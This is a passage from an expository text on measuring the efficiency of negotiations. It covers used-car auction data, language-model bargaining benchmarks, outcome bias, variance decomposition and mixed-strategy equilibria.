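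Nobody had assigned these traders reservation values, so Larsen had to estimate them after allowing for differences between the cars. An ascending auction stops at roughly the second-highest bidder's value, and from the spread of these prices Larsen calculated the spread of buyers' values. Sellers' replies to the first offer gave bounds on theirs. A seller who accepts 6,000 dollars values the car at no more than that, and a seller who walks away values it at no less. The share who accept is therefore the smallest possible share of sellers with values below 6,000, and the share who do anything other than walk away is the largest. Because these are bounds, the results are ranges. For cars sold by dealers, they are:

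| | Average joint gain per negotiation | Probability of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Second-best | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| One final demand by the seller | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

The ranges are wide, but the differences between rows are known more precisely. The second-best would produce noticeably fewer sales than the first-best, but its surplus is only 9 to 59 dollars lower because the sales it misses are worth little. Actual bargaining falls short of the second-best by 377 to 1,123 dollars.

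Across dealers and large institutional sellers, 17 to 24% of bargaining pairs failed to trade although the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures make up over half of all impasses, by Larsen's estimate, and the pairs lost 12 to 23% of the available gains. (Larsen calls the constrained standard "ex-ante efficient", which corresponds to "ex ante incentive efficient" in the table of six concepts.)

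Private information can explain only a small part of this loss. Larsen suggests that the traders may have settled into one of the less efficient equilibria, or that alternating offers may be inefficient however people use them. A third possibility is that the second-best is an unrealistic standard, since it may require complicated rules and a designer who knows how everyone's values are distributed. The row for a single final demand partly weakens that objection, because the rule is simple and would raise the joint gain at both ends of the range if sellers could stick to it. Buyers would do worse, with an average gain of 474 to 649 dollars instead of 822 to 845.

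The estimates assume that, given the car's known qualities, each trader's value is independent of the others'. Larsen accepts that their values probably share some common element. If one dealer's low bid made another suspect a fault in the car, some refusals that look wasteful may have been sensible. A gap of several hundred dollars leaves room for a good deal of such error, though nobody has measured it.

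### Language models against an equilibrium

A scorer can also ask what two fully rational agents would have obtained under the actual rules. Liang and Xu did this for 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer orders stock from a seller, whose cost is 30 per unit. The buyer then resells the stock at 60 per unit. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They alternate offers of a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, with the penalty for delay described earlier.

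In the computed equilibrium, a buyer who moves first makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a buyer with high demand accepts, while one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Negotiations in the equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average. The main analysis compares the results given earlier with the equilibrium's, using 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

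| | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Share of first-best surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of first-best surplus after delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Rational agents would lose almost nothing to private information in this game, so private information cannot explain the models' loss of 4.6 percentage points before counting delay. Of these points, 2.9 come from poor terms in otherwise profitable contracts, 0.6 from contracts that lose money for one party, and the rest from failed negotiations.

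Delay reduces the surplus the models obtain by 21 to 34 points of the first-best, depending on how patient the experimenters made each side. The 66.2% should be compared with the equilibrium's 96.4%, since even rational agents sometimes need a second round. Delay also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash each obtained 98.7% of the surplus before delay, but Qwen took 3.75 rounds and Gemini took 2.45, and after delay they scored 50.8% and 79.3%. Liang and Xu present the discounted figures as a stress test, because the prompt sets the penalty and a round between two models takes only seconds.

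The unprofitable contracts, which both sides were prompted to refuse, came mostly from two older models without a separate reasoning stage. They resulted from 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but no more than 2.9% for any of the other seven models. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the stock. The buyer's calculation is harder because it has to estimate sales under uncertain demand, while the seller only multiplies its unit cost by the quantity.

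The equilibrium is a reasonable standard for a pair, but distance from it is a poor measure of one agent's skill. When the companies' leading models bargained with each other, Gemini-3-Pro's share as buyer differed from the equilibrium share by 21.5 points on average, compared with 9.5 for GPT-5.2. Yet Gemini won the most surplus. An equilibrium strategy is the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, and these opponents did not. A demanding opening offer that a rational seller would have rejected could succeed against a seller inclined to compromise.

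### A reference policy for one agent

An evaluator scoring one agent's policy needs to know the best result available against a particular kind of counterpart. Zhang and colleagues designed TERMS-Bench so that they could calculate this result. Their programmed counterpart has a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The evaluator fixes the probabilities of these traits, called a **prior**, in advance.

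The program never accepts an offer outside its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is generous, the program's urgency is high, or the deadline is near. A neutral counterpart with medium urgency moves about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit with each counteroffer if the agent has not conceded, so after three counteroffers it has moved about 59% of the original distance. The program can walk away only in the later rounds, and only from an offer outside its limit. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them.

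Zhang and colleagues had every agent play the same 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of six counterpart versions and three kinds of scenario. The counterpart versions differ in how strongly they react to the agent's concessions and in whether their tone reveals their stance. The scenarios are ordinary feasible ones, feasible ones with a more urgent counterpart, and infeasible ones.

The reference policy is computed by working backwards from the last round. At each point, the calculation compares accepting the current price, leaving, and making each possible counteroffer. It weights the counterpart's likely replies by their probabilities and, after each reply, updates the probabilities of the hidden traits by Bayes' rule. It covers roughly 300 combinations of traits and 50 prices.

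The first three columns of the main results below cover only feasible episodes. The three "fixed" agents are simple programs that move a constant percentage of the remaining distance toward their own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Share of surplus won | Feasible deals closed | Share won in closed deals | Episodes with serious rule violations | Percentage of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
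| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 1.33% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 67.2% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 64.1% | 0.06% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 63.3% | 0.61% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 61.4% | 2.06% | 67.7% |
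| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 1.50% | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 61.4% | 0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.06% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Fixed 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Fixed 10% | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Fixed 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 0% | 31.3% |

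Sampling error could account for some of the small differences between neighbours. The larger ones could not, and all three fixed programs outscored GPT-4o-mini.

The last column is a fairer measure of skill than the first. Winning 100% of the surplus would mean pushing every counterpart exactly to its limit, and even the reference policy cannot do that, because the limit is hidden from it. The reference policy does have one unfair advantage, which is that it is given the labels for tone and posture behind the counterpart's messages, while the agents get only the text. The gap between the reference policy and the agents therefore somewhat overstates what the agents could have gained.

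Zhang and colleagues then split the gap by giving the models extra information. In one condition the model received a summary of the correct probabilities for the hidden traits, updated every round. In another it was told the traits themselves. Writing U for the average gain in each condition, the parts are:

- inference: U(given probabilities) − U(no help)
- uncertainty: U(told the traits) − U(given probabilities)
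- control: U(reference) − U(told the traits)

The shares add up to the whole gap between the unaided model and the reference. Zhang and colleagues give most of them directly, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

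GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even when it knew the counterpart's limit, so better guesses about the limit would not have helped it much. Claude Opus 4.7 gained a great deal from knowing the actual limit but almost nothing from knowing the correct probabilities. A developer would respond differently to these two results, but the totals alone would have shown only that one gap was larger.

The uncertainty part needs careful reading because neither an agent in a real negotiation nor the reference policy is told the other side's limit. A model with knowledge of the traits can therefore beat the reference, and a control figure below zero, such as Claude Opus 4.7's, means that it did. The other two shares then add up to more than 100%.

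Other results suggest the models had trouble using information. Their estimates of the counterpart's traits did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Every model also won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the surplus when the counterpart's tone gave reliable clues to its stance than when it gave none. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

### What each yardstick needs, and what a wrong prior does

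| Yardstick | What the scorer must know | Effect of a wrong prior |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | Both reservation values in each episode | None on the score of an episode, but an unrepresentative mix of scenarios distorts the average |
| Second-best | How both sides' private values are distributed | Excuses too much of the loss, or too little |
| Equilibrium | The distributions, the rules, the cost of delay and which equilibrium to expect | Sets the wrong target for timing, terms and division |
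| Reference policy | The distribution of counterparts and how each kind behaves | Rewards agents for suiting counterparts they will not meet |

In the used-car market, the dealers' pairs obtained 77 to 83% of the first-best. Under Larsen's estimated distributions, which overlap much less than two identical uniform ones, the second-best is at least 98% of the first-best, so most of the loss was avoidable. Someone who assumed the standard uniform case would set the second-best at 84.4% and wrongly conclude that the dealers had achieved nearly everything possible.

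A reference policy can fail in the same way. If it is designed for buyers whose values lie anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, it demands 50. If every buyer in the test values the item at 60 or more, an agent that always demands 60 will earn 120% of the reference. A score that stays above 100% over many episodes is a sign that something in the calculation doesn't match the test.

The second-best may not fit the agents' motives, because it assumes that they hide or misstate their values whenever they would gain by it. Two agents that wrote down their true values in the sealed-bid game would make every worthwhile trade and obtain 119% of the second-best. Language models may be partly honest in this way. In Liang and Xu's experiments, buyers with high demand seldom pretended to have low demand, and how often they did so didn't vary with the incentives as the theory predicts. An evaluator who applies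 the second-best to such agents could excuse losses that their honesty had made avoidable. A client might still prefer an agent that doesn't reveal its limit.

Rerunning a test with a different prior shows how much the ranking depends on the prior. Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented price ranges with the price histories of 831 Amazon products, which made the range of acceptable prices about ten times narrower relative to the prices an agent could propose. The rankings of eleven models under the two priors had a correlation of 0.90, although the stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose. The counterpart's program stayed the same, so the ranking could still change against a seller that concedes differently.

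## Judging one failed negotiation

The second-best, the equilibrium and the reference policy all describe averages over many episodes. Often there is only one episode to judge. A client complains that its agent lost a sale, for instance, and someone has to read the transcript and decide whether the agent did anything wrong. It helps to ask six questions in a fixed order. ("Fallback" here means what a party gets if there is no deal.)

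| Question | What the scorer needs | Can one transcript prove a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the episode feasible, counting outside options? | Both reservation values | No, it can only prove a loss |
| 2. What did each side know at each move? | Prompts, rules and earlier messages | No, but the later answers depend on it |
| 3. Did a party refuse a final offer better than its fallback? | That party's own limit, and the rules | Yes |
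| 4. Was the demand the best one under any plausible belief? | The likely spread of the other side's limits | Only if the prompt gave that spread, or the demand could never succeed |
| 5. Did the party adjust to what it learned? | How often a refusal is a bluff | Rarely |
| 6. Did it bind itself before it could see the other side's demand? | The rules, and how likely the other side was to do the same | Rarely |

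### Working through the questions

Suppose the camera sale, with the seller's limit at 40 dollars and the buyer's at 70, ended in impasse. The pair lost 30 dollars only if those limits account for what each side could get elsewhere. If a shop nearby sells the same camera for 45 dollars, the buyer's limit is at most 45. If someone else has also offered the seller 50, the seller's limit is 50, and the episode is infeasible. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the limits, so the first question is easy. With real clients it may be the hardest of the six, because nobody may have recorded the alternatives.

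Next, the scorer lists beside each move the information that party had: its prompt, the rules and the messages so far. The list excludes the other side's limit and anything written later. For an LLM agent the list is nearly complete, which is rarely true for a human negotiator. The model's training also gives it ideas about prices, which no transcript contains.

Suppose the buyer's last message offers 55 dollars, no round remains, and the seller refuses. The seller has given up 15 dollars for nothing. No belief about the buyer can justify the refusal, because the buyer can no longer change the result. One transcript is therefore enough to show the mistake, provided that the agent knew the round was the last and that its client cares only about this sale. A seller that will meet the same buyer next month might refuse 55 dollars today to get better offers then.

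If another round remains, the same refusal is a gamble. A seller that turns down 55 dollars in the hope of getting 65 risks a gain of 15 dollars for a possible gain of 25, which raises its expected gain if the chance of success is above 60%. The transcript doesn't show what that chance was.

A few other moves are mistakes whatever the agent believes. If the prompt gives 100 dollars as the most that any buyer would pay, a final demand of 120 cannot earn anything. An agent also has no good reason to propose terms that would leave its client worse off than no deal. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) counted such proposals in a six-party negotiation game, using only each agent's own minimum score. GPT-4o mini made them in 11.15% of rounds and Llama 3.3 70B in 7.3%. Weaker models made the same kind of mistake in Liang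 and Xu's tests when they accepted unprofitable contracts.

Whether a demand was too high depends on what the seller believed about the buyer's value. In the one-demand example, demanding 90 dollars earns more on average than demanding 50 only if more than five-ninths (56%) of the buyers who would pay 50 would also pay 90. When all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, only 20% of them would. If the prompt gave the seller that distribution, demanding 90 was a mistake. The impasse isn't needed to show this, because the demand would have been the same mistake if the buyer had accepted.

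If the prompt gave no distribution, the scorer has to look for a reason the seller might have expected so many eager buyers, such as a remark by the buyer about having paid 95 last time. A demand of 70 is much easier to defend. It earns more on average than a demand of 50 if more than about 71% of the buyers who would pay 50 would also pay 70. Under the even distribution 60% would, so a slightly more optimistic view of the market is enough to justify it. One transcript can't show that such a demand was too high, because it is too high only on average and only under some beliefs.

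A refusal gives the seller information, and the scorer should check whether the seller used it. In the one-demand example, after a buyer refuses 50, the best second demand is 25, unless some buyers with higher values are holding out for a lower price. If values are evenly spread above and below 50, repeating the demand of 50 is best once these buyers make up at least half of those who refuse. A scorer with one transcript sees the refusal but doesn't know what share of refusing buyers are holding out.

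How well agents adjust may depend on whether they can see that something went wrong. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a limited supply of resources over four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixtures of the resources. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their demands simultaneously. If their combined demands exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. When the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated an allocation that had just left them with nothing only 0.6% of the time, but they repeated their allocation 29.2% of the time when they had earned something and could have earned more. Neither agent saw the other's reward unless the other disclosed it, so this second kind of failure was harder to notice.

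Yao and colleagues' game also shows why the sixth question is difficult. The agents demanded too much in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% of the rounds where their goals conflicted most. When two agents each claim 60% without seeing the other's claim, as in DiGiovanni's example of AIs that bind their successors, the transcript gives no reason to blame one agent more than the other. Where the rules let an agent wait, binding itself early is a gamble, because the other side may give way or may already have bound itself.

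Blame is easier to assign when the agents had already agreed on a split, because a scorer can compare that split with their final demands and see who departed from it. A judge model labeled 41.7% of the rounds with excessive demands as ones in which an agent had abandoned an agreement made during the conversation. This percentage is rough, since the judge model's labels matched human annotators' only moderately well.

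### What one impasse is worth as evidence

A scorer who knows only that a feasible episode failed can still learn something about the agent. Suppose a reasonable policy fails in 10% of feasible episodes and an over-demanding one in 40%, and that the two seemed equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is over-demanding after one impasse is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%.

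A scorer who condemned every agent on this evidence would be wrong one time in five.

More episodes don't always make the scorer more certain. Each impasse multiplies the odds that the agent is over-demanding by 4 (40% divided by 10%), and each deal multiplies them by 2/3 (60% divided by 90%). Three impasses in ten episodes multiply the odds by 4³ × (2/3)⁷, or about 3.75, which gives a probability of 79%. This is slightly lower than the probability after a single impasse, because three impasses in ten fall between the one expected from a reasonable policy and the four expected from an over-demanding one.

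The 80% also depends on how common over-demanding agents are. If only one agent in ten is over-demanding, a single impasse raises the probability to 31%. The calculation also assumes that the counterpart is not over-demanding, although either party's demands can cause an impasse. Suppose instead that each agent has a 50% chance of being over-demanding, and that negotiations fail 10% of the time if neither agent is, 40% if one is and 70% if both are. One impasse then raises the probability for either agent to 69%.

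How the episode reached the scorer can matter even more. If someone ran twenty episodes and passed on one because it failed, the scorer has learned only that at least one failed. A reasonable policy produces at least one failure in 88% of such batches and an over-demanding policy does so in almost all of them, so the probability that the policy is over-demanding rises only from 50% to 53%. Customer complaints and incident reports are selected in much the same way.

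Knowing the reservation values can make an impasse much more or much less informative. Suppose a seller in the one-demand example always demands 50 dollars or always demands 70, and the scorer considers the two policies equally likely. They fail in 50% and 70% of episodes, so an impasse alone raises the probability of the higher demand from 50% to 58%. If the scorer learns that the buyer valued the item at 30, the impasse is no evidence of which policy the seller used, because both demands would have failed. If the buyer valued it at 60, the seller must have demanded 70.

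### The danger of hindsight

If an agent's policy or information is unknown, a scorer can legitimately treat the outcome as evidence about the agent. Once the scorer knows everything the agent knew when it acted, the outcome provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) made this distinction in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* and tested whether people respect it.

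In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 participants and again found the bias.

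Someone scoring a negotiation usually knows the other side's limit as well, and so knows what a different demand would have achieved. Such knowledge also affects judgement. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses between 200 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 300 dollars. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice of the 200 dollars at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a demand of 50 dollars looks foolish to a scorer who has just read that the buyer would have paid 45. One precaution is to have one person judge the demand from the prompt and earlier messages, without seeing the ending or the other side's limit, and have someone else calculate the loss.

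In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) judged settlement decisions in lawsuits by outcome alone. They studied 2,054 civil cases in California that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks had failed, and compared each result with the plaintiff's last demand and the defendant's last offer. They counted a "decision error" when a party rejected the other side's proposal and then got a result that was financially the same or worse. They stress that this is a mathematical calculation and doesn't imply that an attorney was negligent.

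| | Share of cases | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff erred | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendant erred | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | – |

Plaintiffs were worse negotiators than defendants by error rate but better by cost, since defendants' errors cost about ten times as much even when averaged over all the cases. The two measures rank them differently because trial awards are so uneven. A plaintiff who refuses an offer usually loses a modest sum and occasionally wins a very large one. When plaintiffs erred, they had turned down $48,700 on average and received $5,700. When defendants erred, they had refused to pay $770,900 on average and then had to pay $1.9 million.

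Neither measure shows that refusing was a bad policy. Across all the cases, the figures imply an average award of about $536,000, an average last offer of $112,000 and an average last demand of $667,000. So before legal costs, both sides did better on average than if they had accepted the other's last proposal. In medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs erred 81% of the time, yet awards averaged $235,000 and last offers $31,000. A few very large awards account for much of that gap, so an injured person who sues once might sensibly prefer a smaller sum for certain.

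Decision errors don't measure the loss to the pair either. As with Fearon's wars, the pair loses the cost of the fight, even in the 14.5% of cases without an error. The study also leaves out cases that settled, so it can't show how often refusing one offer led to a better one.

### When the parties agree and still lose

A scorer who examines only impasses may miss most of the lost value. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 160 job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings per issue, and each side had a private table of how many points it would get for each setting. On one issue, both sides wanted the same setting, as when an employer and a new employee both prefer an early start date. Each scenario had only 3,125 possible packages, so the researchers could check them all.

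The models reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations. One of the 154 agreements (0.7%) was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other package would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. In 76.6% of the agreements, the models failed to choose the best option on the issue where they wanted the same thing. On average, an agreement fell 20.5% short of the points available to the pair. An agreement was feasible in every scenario, so the six impasses were failures too. But even if we count each impasse as losing all the available points, the agreements lost about five times as many in total.

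The 0.7% understates how well the agents did, because a deal that was one small change away from optimal still counts as a failure. The 20.5% understates how much they lost, because Li and colleagues measured the loss against all the points, including the 30 that each side required before it would accept a deal. If the best package was worth 150 points to the pair and the agents obtained 119, they lost about 20.5% of the points but 34% of the surplus.

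Neither side could see the other's points, which might excuse some of this. Li and colleagues told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully in half of the negotiations and allowed them to misrepresent their priorities in the other half. The loss was 19.5% with the honest instruction and 21.6% without it, a difference that could be chance, so deception explains little of the loss. Honest agents might still not have volunteered useful facts, but their partners could have found the shared preference by asking about each issue.

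Li and colleagues also calculated how well the agents would have done by picking at random from the packages both sides would accept. A random package is Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time, gives up 24.1% of the points and gets the shared issue right 24.8% of the time. The agents' deals gave up 3.7 percentage points less than the random packages and were no better on the other two measures. Private preferences can explain why agents fall short of the best package, but they hardly justify doing little better than chance after a conversation.

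The agents may have misread each other. When Li and colleagues gave a model the transcript and one side's points, it identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time and misjudged that side's limit by 22.9 points on average. They then had the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own table of points. It identified the top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the judged side's, but only 51.6% when its table was inverted. It seems to have used its own table to fill gaps in the evidence. These results all come from one model, so others may do better.

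Yao and colleagues tested the excuse more directly by showing both agents each other's projects before they talked. Across 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the pair's share of the best possible joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, so hidden projects accounted for a little over a quarter of the shortfall. The pair did not reach the best joint result more often (52.9% of rounds before and 50.0% after), even though each model could find the best allocation when it worked alone with full information. In a smaller run of 12 games, the researchers also revealed how each agent earned its rewards, and the agents reached the best joint result in 64.6% of rounds. Some of the remaining loss may therefore have come from private information.

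Poor deals are also common when agents bargain over other terms as well as price. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which agents negotiate price along with terms such as lease length or delivery speed. Depending on the model, 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, but the average agreement obtained only 57% to 67% of the available surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto optimal deals, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Liu and colleagues counted deals within five percentage points of the maximum surplus as reaching the frontier, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 0.7% in Li and colleagues' stricter test. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both close to the frontier and fairly evenly divided. The prompts told the agents to keep their preferences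 confidential, so those instructions, rather than poor bargaining, may explain some of the lost surplus.

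## Separating the sources of randomness

Repeating the camera sale many times averages out the agents' random choices, but we need new scenarios to learn how the same agents would do with a bicycle, where they might have more or less to gain.

### What varies from one episode to the next

| Source | What changes | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The goods, the terms open to negotiation, the deadline | Part of the score. Draw scenarios from the range the agents will meet |
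| Private values | Each side's limit and priorities | Part of the score. Fix their distribution in advance |
| Who moves first | Which side makes the opening offer | Part of the score if one side always opens in real use, otherwise a nuisance to balance |
| Layout of the prompt | Labels, and the order in which it lists the options | A nuisance to balance |
| Each agent's sampling | Words and moves chosen at random | The probabilities are part of the policy, but the particular draws are a nuisance |
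| Computing system | Rounding, server load, retries, time-outs | A nuisance, unless clients will use the same system |

When a policy samples its actions, its probabilities are easy to confuse with the actual draws. If a seller demands 60 dollars with probability one third, that probability is part of its policy and belongs in the score. Whether the demand came up three times or five in a batch of ten is luck, and a good estimate shouldn't depend on it.

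Whether the choice of scenarios adds error depends on what the scorer wants to claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. A learner needs to pass only those questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Similarly, a firm that renews the same twenty contracts every month can treat them as the whole population. But most scorers want to say something about negotiations they haven't run. For them, the choice of scenarios is a source of error, and repeating each scenario doesn't remove it.

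Agents that use tools add further sources of randomness. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list ambiguous instructions, tool errors, limits on how often an agent may call a service, and lenient rules for marking answers. In their tests, they counted any run that took more than 120 seconds as a wrong answer. That rule makes sense if a client would also have given up waiting. In a negotiation, though, a time-out looks exactly like an impasse, so a scorer who doesn't record time-outs separately will mistake server delays for failed bargaining.

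### Splitting the variance

Write Y for the pair's result in one episode and s for the scenario, including the private values. The **law of total variance** is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | s]) + E[Var(Y | s)].

E[Y | s] is the average result over many runs of scenario s. The first term, the scenario variance, measures how much these averages differ between scenarios. The second term, the sampling noise, is the variance between repeated runs of one scenario, averaged over all scenarios.

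Suppose half the scenarios in a test are easy and half are hard, all are feasible, and Y is 1 for a deal and 0 for an impasse. Three pairs of agents could each close half of their episodes in very different ways:

| Chance of a deal, easy scenarios | Chance of a deal, hard scenarios | Scenario variance | Sampling noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
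| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the scorer runs each scenario once and doesn't know which are hard, the three pairs look the same. The scorer can distinguish them by running each scenario several times. A developer would study the hard scenarios for the pair in the top row, and compare successful and failed runs of the same scenario for the pair in the bottom row.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this law to tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance from sampling the model's answers is 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance in a single run comes from the model's randomness.

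To estimate the two parts, run each scenario K times. For each scenario, add up the squared differences between its runs and their average, and divide by K − 1. The mean of these figures over all scenarios estimates the sampling noise. The scenario variance is

(variance of the scenario averages) − (sampling noise)/K.

For example, a pair runs four scenarios four times each and closes 4, 3, 1 and 0 deals. The sampling noise is 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, or 0.125 on average. The scenario averages are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, with a variance of 0.156. Subtracting 0.125/4 leaves a scenario variance of 0.125, so each source accounts for half of the total.

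The subtraction is necessary because an average of a few runs depends partly on luck. Suppose every scenario has a 50% chance of a deal and the scorer runs each one twice. Some scenarios will show two deals and others none, and the variance of the averages will be about 0.125, although the scenarios don't differ. Adding scenarios doesn't remove this error. When Wang left out the subtraction on mathematics problems with five answers each, the estimates were still off by about 70% with 2,000 problems.

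A common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and look at the spread of the final scores. Because every run uses the same scenarios, this measures only sampling noise, and it does so imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 coin-flip questions with five answers each and estimated the noise first from the five final scores and then from the individual questions. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second.

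Mustahsan and colleagues report the split as the **intraclass correlation**, which is the variance between questions divided by the total variance. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. On GAIA's hardest level, about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between runs of the same question.

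They treat a high ratio as a sign of a consistent agent, which can be misleading. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly and had a ratio of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and had a ratio of 0.63. The variances behind these ratios imply that GPT-5 had about twice as much sampling noise (0.094 against 0.043). Its ratio was higher only because its results differed much more between questions, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. A pair of negotiators that closed 95% of episodes in every scenario would have a ratio of zero, though few clients would call it unreliable. It is safer to report both variances.

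The ratio also changed as Mustahsan and colleagues added runs. For GPT-4o on the middle level of GAIA, it fell from 0.706 with two runs per question to 0.662 with 64. Their formula for the variance between questions leaves out the subtraction described above, and that omission alone would produce a ratio of about 0.71 with two runs. Much of the apparent need for more runs therefore comes from a bias that a scorer can correct.

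### Randomising on purpose

Sampling noise is not always a defect, because some good policies are random. Suppose two agents divide 100 dollars by each demanding either 60 or 40 at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what it demanded, and nobody gets what is left over.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
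| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If one agent demands 60 and the other 40, neither can gain by changing its demand. But two copies of the same agent, with the same instructions and no way to communicate, cannot arrange which of them will demand 60. They can instead choose at random. If agent B demands 60 with probability q, agent A earns 60(1 − q) on average by demanding 60, and 40 for certain by demanding 40. These payoffs are equal when q = 1/3. When both agents demand 60 with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing its own policy, so this is a **mixed equilibrium**.

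Both agents demand 60 in 1/9 of the episodes, and these end in impasse. In another 4/9, one demands 60 and the other 40, which uses the whole 100 dollars. In the remaining 4/9, both demand 40 and leave 20 dollars unclaimed. The average efficiency is 80%. Neither agent has made a mistake in the failed episodes, and removing the randomness from only one agent's policy wouldn't improve that policy.

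The pair could obtain the full 100 dollars every time if both agents saw the same coin toss and had agreed that heads gives A 60 dollars and B 40, and tails does the reverse. Each would then average 50 dollars instead of 40, and neither would have a reason to ignore the coin, since demanding 60 against a demand of 60 earns nothing. The 20% loss comes from randomising separately. Two copies with the same policy that randomise separately can average at most 83.3% of the total, which they reach when each demands 60 one time in six.

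Current language models seem poor at randomising on purpose. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a specified probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a gene-matching task, five models worked out that they should choose one gene 40% of the time, but almost never chose it.

A scorer who looks only at averages could miss this habit. If two models each set the probability of demanding 60 at 1/3 but always took the likelier option, both would demand 40. Every episode would be 80% efficient, the same as the equilibrium average, with no impasses. If the possible demands were 80 and 20 instead, the equilibrium probability of the higher demand would rise to 3/4 and average efficiency would be 40%, but models that always took the likelier option would both demand 80 and get nothing.

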